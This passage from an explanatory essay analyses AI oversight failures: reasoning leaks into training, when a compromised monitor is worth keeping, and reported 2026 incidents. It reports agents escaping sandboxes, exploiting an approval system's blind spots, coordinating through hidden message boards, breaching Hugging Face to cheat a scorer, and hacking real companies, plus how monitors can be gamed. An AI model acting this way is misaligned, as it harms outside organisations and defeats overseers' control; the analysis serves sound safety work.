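### How later models can inherit the damage

Fixing the reward code doesn't fix models already trained, and it may not fully protect later models, because developers often begin training a new model by having it imitate records from older ones. If an older model has learned to leave certain things out of its reasoning, the new one may learn to do the same, even if no grader ever reads the new model's reasoning.

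Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research says OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs, and worries that OpenAI will find it very hard to identify old effects on those predecessors' reasoning.

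The evidence doesn't establish Thezvi's conclusion that the leaks at Anthropic permanently reduce how far anyone can rely on the reasoning of all its future models. A model trained on an affected model's transcripts can learn to leave things out of its reasoning, but these accounts don't measure how much of that habit survives later training. A developer that still had an unaffected model could measure this by training two otherwise similar models, one on transcripts from the affected model and one on transcripts from the unaffected one.

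Reasoning can also become less informative when graders see only the final output. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models' reasoning reveals considerably less than OpenAI models' reasoning, and that the accidents aren't the main cause. Claude models sometimes reason in their output, which graders are supposed to score, and what the models learn from that scoring may carry over to their chain of thought.

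Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, found another possible cause in two training runs. Both models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour. That model's reasoning gave a misleading picture of what it was doing, whereas the other model's reasoning matched its behaviour. Two runs can't establish how general this is. But OpenAI doesn't attribute GPT-6 Astra's much greater control over its reasoning to direct grading, which also suggests that a ban on grading the reasoning won't be enough to preserve monitorability.

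These indirect effects make it hard to apply a categorical rule to every kind of training influence. If any pressure on the reasoning made a monitor's reports invalid, the reports on probably every current Claude and OpenAI model would be invalid, including models whose reasoning was never accidentally graded. A workable rule would have to cover only direct grading of the reasoning, which developers can detect and prevent, and developers would have to measure the indirect effects separately.

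### Why nobody noticed sooner

Redwood Research counts three incidents at Anthropic. In the first, Opus 4's graders saw its reasoning, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether avoiding this was a priority. In the second, an error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The third was the larger error that Anthropic disclosed with Mythos Preview. Redwood argues that after the second incident, Anthropic should have changed its process to prevent the same kind of mistake from happening again.

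Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process for catching most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation. An employee could have inspected 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes had exposed reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one would have been over 99.9%. At the 0.2% that Anthropic now estimates for Opus 4.6, the chance would have been only about 18%. Smaller leaks need an automatic test, such as changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

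In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. OpenAI then disclosed that it hadn't. Even informed outsiders couldn't tell from the models' behaviour that graders had been reading the reasoning. A company that never searched its old training runs could have kept believing it had followed its rule.

Redwood worries less about these particular models than about what the mistakes imply for more dangerous ones. As AI systems do more of the work of building new models, people will check less of it, and an error in the training process could make every safety test that depends on that process misleading. Anthropic has since introduced controls meant to reduce the exposed share to below 0.1% of episodes, according to Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news. In a run of ten million episodes, that target would still allow nearly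 10,000 to be exposed.

### What a categorical rule would have required

Both companies kept their ban on training against the reasoning and kept using monitors that read it. The ban was strict, but they treated the consequences of a breach as a matter of degree.

A categorical rule could have required three things of the developers, some much more demanding than others. The mildest would have been to stop treating a lack of incriminating reasoning as evidence that an affected model was safe. This would have changed little for Anthropic, which already held that reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general, and whose risk report didn't depend much on it. OpenAI would have given up more, because its monitors catch far more when they can read the reasoning. It would have needed more human review or tighter limits on what the models could do.

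The next step would have been to retrain the affected models from a point before the exposure, and to withdraw the released ones until replacements were ready. OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't easily estimate the cost. But retraining is possible, since OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant as a test. Anthropic also retrained a model after a different mistake, which thezvi also describes. Because of a bug, a dataset meant to teach the model to admit bad behaviour also taught it to behave badly. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from before the error, and the restarted run led to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those two models had their reasoning exposed in at least 2.7% of their episodes.

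Anthropic could see the effects of the first mistake in the model's behavior, and restarting removed a known cause. A developer who accidentally trains on a model's reasoning has less incentive to restart, because the harm may not be visible. For the same reason, a defender of categorical invalidation would want a fixed rule for such cases.

The strictest version would also have barred the companies from training new models on transcripts from affected ones. At Anthropic, this could have ruled out most recent models as sources. The company would then have had to use transcripts from older, weaker models, which may have had problems of their own, or find another way to teach a new model to reason.

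OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that it needed to retrain. Retraining GPT-5.4 Instant did not improve monitorability. If Redwood's 3% estimate is about right, the expected loss is also modest. Suppose a monitor would otherwise miss 10% of the cases in which a model has bad goals, and there is a 3% chance that the grading made it miss all of them. Its expected miss rate rises to about 13%, which justifies giving the monitor's results somewhat less weight.

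Mythos Preview is a harder case because the exposure was larger, one relevant test got worse, and Anthropic had no retrained version for comparison. If thezvi's account of the company's later view is right, Anthropic should have stopped counting clean reasoning as evidence in the model's favour until it had tested monitors against that model. In the meantime, it could have kept the monitors running and acted on their alarms. Whether the damage also justified retraining depends on how much of it came from the leak rather than the model's greater ability, and the published tests can't separate the two.

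None of the accounts describes a harmful act that a monitor missed because of the accidental grading, but this is weak reassurance because a missed act might never come to light. The case for a strict ban doesn't depend on finding one, since Redwood estimates that a couple of person-weeks of work before training would probably have prevented most of the exposure. The case for discarding a model afterwards is weaker, and requiring it every time would have given OpenAI a strong reason not to scan its old training runs.

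## When is it safer to switch a monitor off than to keep using it?

Voiding the 400 all-clears settles how far the company should trust last week's reports, but it still has to decide what to do with the monitor. It has four options:

- It can keep using the monitor as before.
- It can keep the monitor running but ignore its all-clears and act only on its alarms, which hold up better after a breach.
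- It can switch the monitor off and let the agent work under other checks, such as human review.
- It can pause the agent.

A monitor that misses half of all harmful events seems better than no monitor, just as a smoke detector that misses half of all fires is better than none. A theorem in decision theory supports this intuition, and its assumptions help identify the cases where the intuition is wrong.

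### Why free information shouldn't hurt

In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free information before choosing. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

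In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 batches are harmful, and the monitor misses 10% of harmful batches and flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose releasing a harmful batch costs $1,000, while having a person inspect a batch costs $20 and always reveals any harm. Without the monitor, releasing a batch uninspected loses $10 on average, which is less than the $20 cost of inspecting it. The company therefore releases everything and loses $100,000.

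With an intact monitor, the company spends $11,700 inspecting the 585 flagged batches and loses $10,000 on the 10 harmful batches the monitor passed, for a total of $21,700. If the agent can force an all-clear on half of the harmful batches, the total rises to $65,800. If the agent can force an all-clear on all of them, and the company knows this, the company ignores the monitor and loses the same $100,000 as before. The monitor becomes less useful as the agent's control grows, but having it is never worse than having no monitor.

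The general proof compares two quantities:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ)

Here each Eₖ is a report the monitor might give, P(Eₖ) is its probability, and EU(a | Eₖ) is how well the company expects action *a* to turn out after that report. The company picks the best action for each report on the left side, and one action for all reports on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because a company that sees the reports can always choose the same action every time.

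An unreliable source can still be worth hearing. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, gives the example of a free tip about a horse race, which is worth hearing as long as the listener has some opinion about how often the tipster is right. But the theorem only guarantees a better result in expectation, judged by that opinion. If the opinion is wrong, the listener can end up much worse off.

Suppose a harmful batch costs $5,000 instead of $1,000. Without a monitor, the company would now spend $200,000 to inspect every batch and would catch all the harmful ones. If it has a monitor that it wrongly believes to be intact, and the agent controls all the harmful batches, it inspects 495 harmless batches, releases all 100 harmful ones and loses $509,900. The company loses more with the monitor because it relies on the all-clears instead of inspecting every batch.

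Ahmed and Salow also spell out two conditions. The observation must be free in every sense, taking no time and forgoing no other opportunities, and making it must not affect the events that decide whether an action succeeds. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophy blog post, describes a case where even a free glance out of the window lowers a person's expected winnings, because a predictor has filled two boxes with money according to whether she predicted the glance. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes more generally that the guarantee fails in strategic settings, where an action can change the probabilities of outcomes. An AI system that behaves differently when monitored creates such a setting.

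A monitor can therefore do harm if it does more than inform an ideal decision-maker. It might make people careless, take actions itself, affect the agent's training, give the agent information, use up reviewers' time, or lead the company to give the agent more freedom.

### When people relax because the monitor is on

The best-known evidence on carelessness comes from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others without it. The researchers told those with the computer that it was not perfectly reliable but that their gauges were always right.

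According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), participants with the computer missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while participants without it missed only 3%. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, people followed it anyway about 65% of the time. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for this tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking.

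The computer still improved overall performance. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives an average of 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the computer and 83.68 without it. The computer was wrong on 12 of the 100 events, and people did better with it on the other 88. If people had kept responding to each kind of event in the same way, the advantage would have disappeared once the computer was wrong about 20% of the time. A monitor's owner can't rely on that average, though, because the agent's harmful actions may be the very events that a compromised monitor fails to flag.

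Participants made these mistakes even though they underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They had the cautious opinion that Good's theorem calls for, but they didn't act on it. Aviation Today describes another experiment in which professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and action. Almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message wasn't enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

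This makes it hard to keep a monitor and just tell people to ignore its all-clears. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, telling people they must verify the computer's recommendations, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these reduced either kind of error. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations (an average of 2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events. Those misses are the closest equivalent to trusting a false all-clear.

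Experience doesn't solve the problem either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice couldn't overcome it. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

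The company needs to compare bad advice with no advice, but the radiology figures compare bad advice with good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level people reached without advice.

Recent studies of AI agents suggest the same thing but are less conclusive. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but when defective code passed the checks, they often missed the problem and remained highly confident. The experiment doesn't show that the passed checks made people less careful, since some defects are hard to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026)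 found in its user studies that people who read a detailed record of an agent's steps also missed small errors with large effects.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found no such harm. On questions where an AI model had low confidence, showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, people did no worse, and their gain of 5.3 points could have been chance. One possible reason is that people saw two competing answers with explanations and could weigh them, whereas people given an all-clear may think there is nothing left to check.

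An all-clear can also mislead people who are paying close attention, if they misunderstand what it measures. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

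The operators had other evidence, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, which they put down to an earlier leak. They might have made the same mistake without the light, but they would have had to work out the valve's position from the temperature and pressure, which the light seemed to make unnecessary. An AI monitor can mislead in the same way. Its all-clear means that it found nothing wrong in the record it received, but staff may take it to mean that the agent did nothing wrong.

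### When the monitor can act

Ignoring a monitor's reports doesn't help if the monitor can act on its own. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Its original design used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and left the motor on. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

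A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people. Boeing then changed the software to compare the two sensors and switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. The rule is categorical, so the software doesn't estimate which sensor is right or push the nose down half as hard. Boeing could make the rule this strict because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

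An AI monitor might be able to cancel an agent's work, restore old files or lock accounts, and it may hold passwords for systems that the agent can't reach. An agent that can influence the monitor may be able to use those powers indirectly, so the company should remove them even if it still wants the monitor's alarms. Switching the monitor off completely is less urgent once it can only report.

The company could reasonably let a compromised monitor keep its power to halt the agent, provided that sudden halts are safe and people can halt the agent too. The monitor will halt the agent less often than it should, but each halt may still prevent harm.

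### When the monitor teaches or informs the agent

If a developer uses a monitor's verdicts as rewards, a false all-clear also teaches the agent to repeat what the monitor wrongly passed. As with accidental training on the reasoning, repairing the monitor does not undo the effect. Staff who have stopped reading the all-clears may forget that an automatic training process still uses them. Disconnecting the monitor from training is therefore urgent, even when the developer wants to keep it for other purposes.

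An agent can get information from a monitor's alarms without any training. Suppose the company lets its agent revise flagged work and resubmit it, and each harmful version has an independent 10% chance of getting past the monitor. The chance that at least one version has passed is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. The monitor still has the 10% miss rate measured on single attempts, but the agent can now use the alarms as feedback on when to try again. The company could avoid this without switching the monitor off by sending alarms only to people and treating each repeated attempt as more suspicious than the last.

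A capable agent may look for such information. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an independent investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. The company should therefore assume that an agent may study any monitor whose verdicts affect its success. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that merely telling a model that a monitor exists can lower the share of attacks the monitor catches.

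### When the monitor takes time from a better check

Good's theorem assumes that getting and using information takes no time or effort, but people have to read alarms. Suppose reviewers have time to read 540 of the 10,000 batches. If the agent controls half of the harmful batches, the monitor raises 540 alarms, 45 of them correct. Reviewers who read 540 batches at random would find about five harmful ones, so at first sight the alarms are still a good use of their time.

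But suppose the reviewers know from experience that 12% of the batches involving customer accounts are harmful. If they read 540 of those instead, they find about 65 harmful ones. Following the alarms was the better choice before the breach, when about 15% of them were correct, but it is now the worse choice, even though the alarms still contain useful information. The company should then switch the monitor off, or at least read the customer-account batches first.

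Extra alarms can also tire the reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a safeguard that decides which of an agent's actions need human approval, using 125 hand-labelled actions. In a model where the reviewer makes more mistakes as requests pile up, safety rose and then fell as the safeguard referred more actions to the reviewer. Turan assumed this fatigue and didn't measure it, so a company can't use the results to find its own limit. Still, a compromised monitor that floods people with alarms could do more damage than a quiet one that misses everything, because it would weaken the human check as well.

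### When the monitor is the reason for the agent's freedom

Companies often let an AI system do more because a safeguard monitors it. For example, Perez describes how Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of organisations. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

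Three days after the public release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm. On 1 July it made Fable 5 available worldwide again, after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method.

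Permission that depends on a safeguard should end when the safeguard fails. If a company let an agent change customer accounts because a monitor was watching it, the company should remove that access when it switches the monitor off. Otherwise, it keeps the extra risk without the protection. Leaving a compromised monitor running can create the same danger, because managers who see it on a list of active safeguards may leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

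### Comparing the options

The company can compare how many harmful events it expects to get through with the monitor on and with it off. Suppose the compromised monitor misses 80% of them. Human reviewers catch 50% of harmful events when they work without the monitor, but they are less careful when it is on and catch only 20% of what it misses.

With the monitor on, the share of harmful events that gets through is the monitor's miss rate times the reviewers' miss rate, or 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With the monitor off, the share falls to 50%, so switching it off is safer even though it was still catching one harmful event in five. If the monitor misses only 50%, then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% gets through with it on, and keeping it on is safer. The two choices are equally safe when the monitor's miss rate is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

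The figures change if the company can keep the monitor's alarms without letting its all-clears affect the reviewers. In the best case, the reviewers still catch 50% of what the monitor misses.

| Monitor's miss rate | Keep as before | Keep, ignore all-clears | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% get through | 25% get through | 50% get through |
| 80% | 64% get through | 40% get through | 50% get through |
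| 100% | 80% get through | 50% get through | 50% get through |

Ignoring the all-clears looks best or tied for best in every row, but this depends on reviewers staying alert. If the monitor misses 80% of events, this option beats switching it off only if reviewers catch more than 37.5% of the events it misses. Reviewers who are as careful as before will catch at least that share. Even if the monitor catches only events they would have caught anyway, they still catch another 30 out of every 100 events, which is 37.5% of the 80 that the monitor misses.

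Skitka's results suggest that telling reviewers to ignore the all-clears won't keep them that careful. The company could hide the monitor's output until reviewers have reached their own verdict, or send the alarms to a separate team. If neither is possible, for instance because the same person reviews the work and handles the alarms, and treats the absence of an alarm as an all-clear, the company should switch the monitor off.

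A company can measure the reviewers' catch rates by staging harmful events with the monitor on and with it off. If the real rates are 20% with it on and 50% with it off, about 40 events in each condition would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Measuring the monitor's miss rate is harder, because the agent may have influenced the monitor. If the company thinks the monitor is equally likely to still miss 10% of harmful events or to now miss all of them, the average miss rate is 55%, and 44% of harmful events get through with the monitor on, compared with 50% with it off. But if the monitor does miss everything, 80% get through, and a company that couldn't survive that shouldn't decide by the average.

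The case for switching a monitor off is also weaker when people are bad at the job themselves, as they often are. On questions that Xu and colleagues took from SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks, a majority vote of people was right 42.2% of the time and the AI model 57.8%. Across all the tasks in their main comparison, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Suppose reviewers catch 25% of harmful events without the monitor, and 20% of the events it misses when they use it. Switching it off then lets 75% of harmful events through, while keeping even the monitor that misses 80% lets 64% through, so it is worth keeping.

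Pausing the agent prevents new harm, but the company loses the agent's work. Pausing is the best option when that work is worth less than the harm expected under the best way of running the agent. Suppose the agent handles 400 batches a week, four of them harmful, and the best way of running it lets 40% of the harmful ones through, or 1.6 a week. If each does $50,000 of damage on average, the expected loss is $80,000 a week. The company should pause the agent if its work is worth $60,000 a week and let it run if the work is worth $100,000.

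Rare disasters can reverse this. If one harmful batch in a hundred would also cause $10 million of damage, the average damage per harmful batch rises to $150,000 and the expected loss to $240,000 a week. The company probably has no data on such events, so it may leave them out of the calculation, which then favours letting the agent run. Pausing also looks better when the repair is quick, because the company loses only a day or two of work and doesn't have to guess how badly the agent has affected the monitor.

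### When pausing needs a fallback

A pause does little harm only if the system can stop in a safe state. A developer can usually save a copy of a model during training, stop the run and continue from that copy later. The pause wastes computing time and delays the model, but nobody depends on a half-trained model. Stopping an agent while it is changing a database is riskier, so engineers should work out beforehand how to complete or reverse unfinished changes.

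The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may stop the system and when. Even a simple stop can do harm. For example, halting an escalator abruptly can injure the people on it. If an agent runs across several services, stopping it in one can leave it running in another.

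Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. In incidents involving agents or physical harm where a stop might have helped, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on how the models interpreted the incident reports. Still, a company that has never tested pausing its system shouldn't assume it can.

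Air traffic control and hospitals can't just stop, because aircraft are already in the air and patients keep arriving, so they need people who can take over. In August 2023 the UK's automatic system for processing flight plans shut down, along with its backup, after receiving a plan it couldn't handle. Staff entered plans by hand, but far more slowly, and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The fallback kept flying safe by greatly reducing the number of flights. A hospital can't reduce its workload as much, because delay can harm patients.

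Suppose a hospital uses AI to help its three radiologists read 300 scans a day, then discovers that the monitor checking the AI is compromised. Each radiologist can read 60 scans a day without the AI, so pausing it would leave 120 unread every day. After three days, 360 patients would be waiting, some with conditions that need treatment within hours. If the hospital had two more radiologists on call, it could read all 300 scans and pause the AI safely. Otherwise, it might do better to keep the AI running, ignore the monitor's all-clears and have the radiologists read the most urgent scans themselves.

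UK financial regulation requires firms to set the maximum disruption that each important service can tolerate, and Shelby proposes extending this requirement to AI failures. If a hospital can tolerate a four-hour backlog and repairing the monitor takes two days, a pause is possible only if a fallback can cover the remaining time.

The people who take over when a monitor is switched off also have to know what is going on. Gaube and colleagues call this a handover and say it requires enough awareness to transfer control safely. An air traffic controller who has spent an hour watching a screen of all-clears may not know which two aircraft are converging. Staff therefore need current information from a source other than the compromised monitor.

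*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that people lose the skill to oversee an AI system when the system does all the work that would maintain that skill. It recommends regular periods of work without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. Such practice should preserve skill, but it probably won't make people more alert when the AI is back on, given the evidence that practice doesn't cure complacency.

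Practice also has to cover the conditions in which people will need the fallback. In the Ethiopian crash, the pilots cut the power to the motor MCAS was using, as a Lion Air crew had done the day before that airline's crash. But by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual control wheel against the force of the air. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

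The software company has an easier decision, because nobody is in danger while its agent is idle. It can stop the agent after its current task, correct the setting, and have reviewers read the three alarms in the meantime. If customers depend on the agent's work every hour, the company needs engineers who can do that work, and it should know before the next breach how much they can handle.

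## What have AI developers done when their own oversight failed?

OpenAI and Anthropic faced these choices in 2026, after their models got past safeguards meant to contain them. In several cases, the company learned only afterwards that a safeguard had been missing or broken.

### What the companies had promised

Before 2026, AI developers had published safety policies with conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes commitments to halt if dangerous capabilities appear before the developer has suitable protections. For example, once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

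In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its categorical pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a real argument for the change, because a careful company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But a rival's progress doesn't improve Anthropic's safeguards, and a company is probably most tempted to overlook faults in its safeguards when the race is close.

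### A model that OpenAI withdrew and brought back

OpenAI withdrew from internal use a long-horizon model that had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's July account of what went wrong. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them to a public website. The model was in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out and submitted the results to the website.

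Besides the sandbox, OpenAI's system for approving the model's actions also failed. The model learned the system's blind spots, and steps that looked acceptable one at a time could add up to something OpenAI would not have approved. Mowshowitz notes that the monitoring at the time caught the misbehaviour only after it had happened.

OpenAI's response was mixed, with a full pause followed by a limited return. The new safeguards included monitoring that could pause a session. To test them, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This was a reasonable check on the repair, but it couldn't show how often the safeguards would miss new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had built them in response to failures like those in the test.

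### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI took much longer to notice its next failure. In July its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run used a shared internal service to leave a message for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment meant to block access. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage of the incident didn't know how significant the activity was.

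By 4 July the agents were using the shared service so heavily that it crashed. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. OpenAI finished the rebuild on 8 July, and the agents regained internet access and started a new message board the same day. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and it began stopping the evaluation that day, 54 days after the first unintended internet access and eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

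The repair in early July was a graded response to what looked like a fault in one service. The agents had crashed the service while doing things they weren't allowed to do, and rebuilding it didn't change the agents. The repair would have made sense if the service had only run out of capacity. If the security team had known what their colleagues saw in May, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations paused.

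OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these evaluations, so none of them wrongly cleared the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later replay, described by NDTV Profit, an improved version raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI had used its investigation to improve detection of this type of behaviour, so the replay can't show how quickly the monitor would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

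After 19 July OpenAI responded much more broadly. It paused the riskiest work in its research clusters and quarantined the weights (the learned numbers) of the research model mainly responsible. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved paused work into more secure environments. The pause came close to a categorical response, but OpenAI lifted it gradually.

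As in the Cincinnati laboratory, the first count of the damage was incomplete. OpenAI later reviewed its models' activity more widely, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. One was Services Australia, which runs a website with statistics on the country's Medicare system. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency that agents had breached the site.

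### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's August rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which settles in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose staff receive 100 such alerts, of which five are real. In 30 minutes, they can show that 80 of the 95 false alarms are false and that three of the five real alerts are real. They would pause the 20 activities they couldn't clear, including all five harmful ones, two of which they couldn't confirm were harmful.

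If staff instead had to prove that an alert was real before pausing anything, they would pause only three jobs and leave two harmful ones running. OpenAI's rule stops those two but also pauses 15 harmless jobs. The rule is worthwhile if letting a harmful job continue is at least 7.5 times as bad as pausing a harmless one, which is almost certainly true for an agent that might be breaking into another company's servers.

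The rule combines both positions. Staff have half an hour to weigh the evidence, but if they are still in doubt when the time is up, they must decide against the agent. OpenAI also required more monitoring for more capable models. It required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools.

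But the rule doesn't address harm that never raises an alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere that found a model's chain of thought doesn't always reveal its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The accidental grading incidents show that such a design can fail unnoticed. The rule also depends on staff being able to stop a job once they decide to, and OpenAI found out in September that this wasn't guaranteed.

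### Anthropic's tests on real companies

Anthropic's best-known failure of the summer came from a wrong setting, like the one in the running example. Models being tested for hacking ability were supposed to have no internet access, and were told so. But some of the tests did have access, and Claude models broke into three real companies. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, about three months after the first.

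Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude had internet access, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about one case per 47,000 runs. A random spot check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of the three.

Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is plausible, since a model that believes it has no internet access may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. But the explanation doesn't make the safeguard any more reliable.

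In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It stopped work in those areas completely, but didn't stop all training. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. That delay doesn't count as a response to a breach, because Anthropic said it was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

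### An alarm that worked and a stop that didn't

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training to search for information got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A configuration error had left a gap in the isolation. This time the monitor worked, raising an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

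If this was one of the severe alerts that the August rule covers, staff should have paused the run within half an hour. The run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had become much better at detecting problems since July, but its ability to intervene had not improved as much. A company that tested only its monitor would have seen a good result and missed the failure to intervene.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for all of its most capable models. This was a large reaction to the known harm, which was that an agent had talked to a chatbot, but it was easier to justify because the automatic stop had failed and other runs might have relied on the same one. A defect in a stop control is hard to notice until someone needs to use it, so the company couldn't infer from the other runs' uneventful progress that their stops worked.

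During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed several previously unknown flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore paused the whole class of work, then let it continue with fewer permissions.

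### Agents that removed their own monitoring

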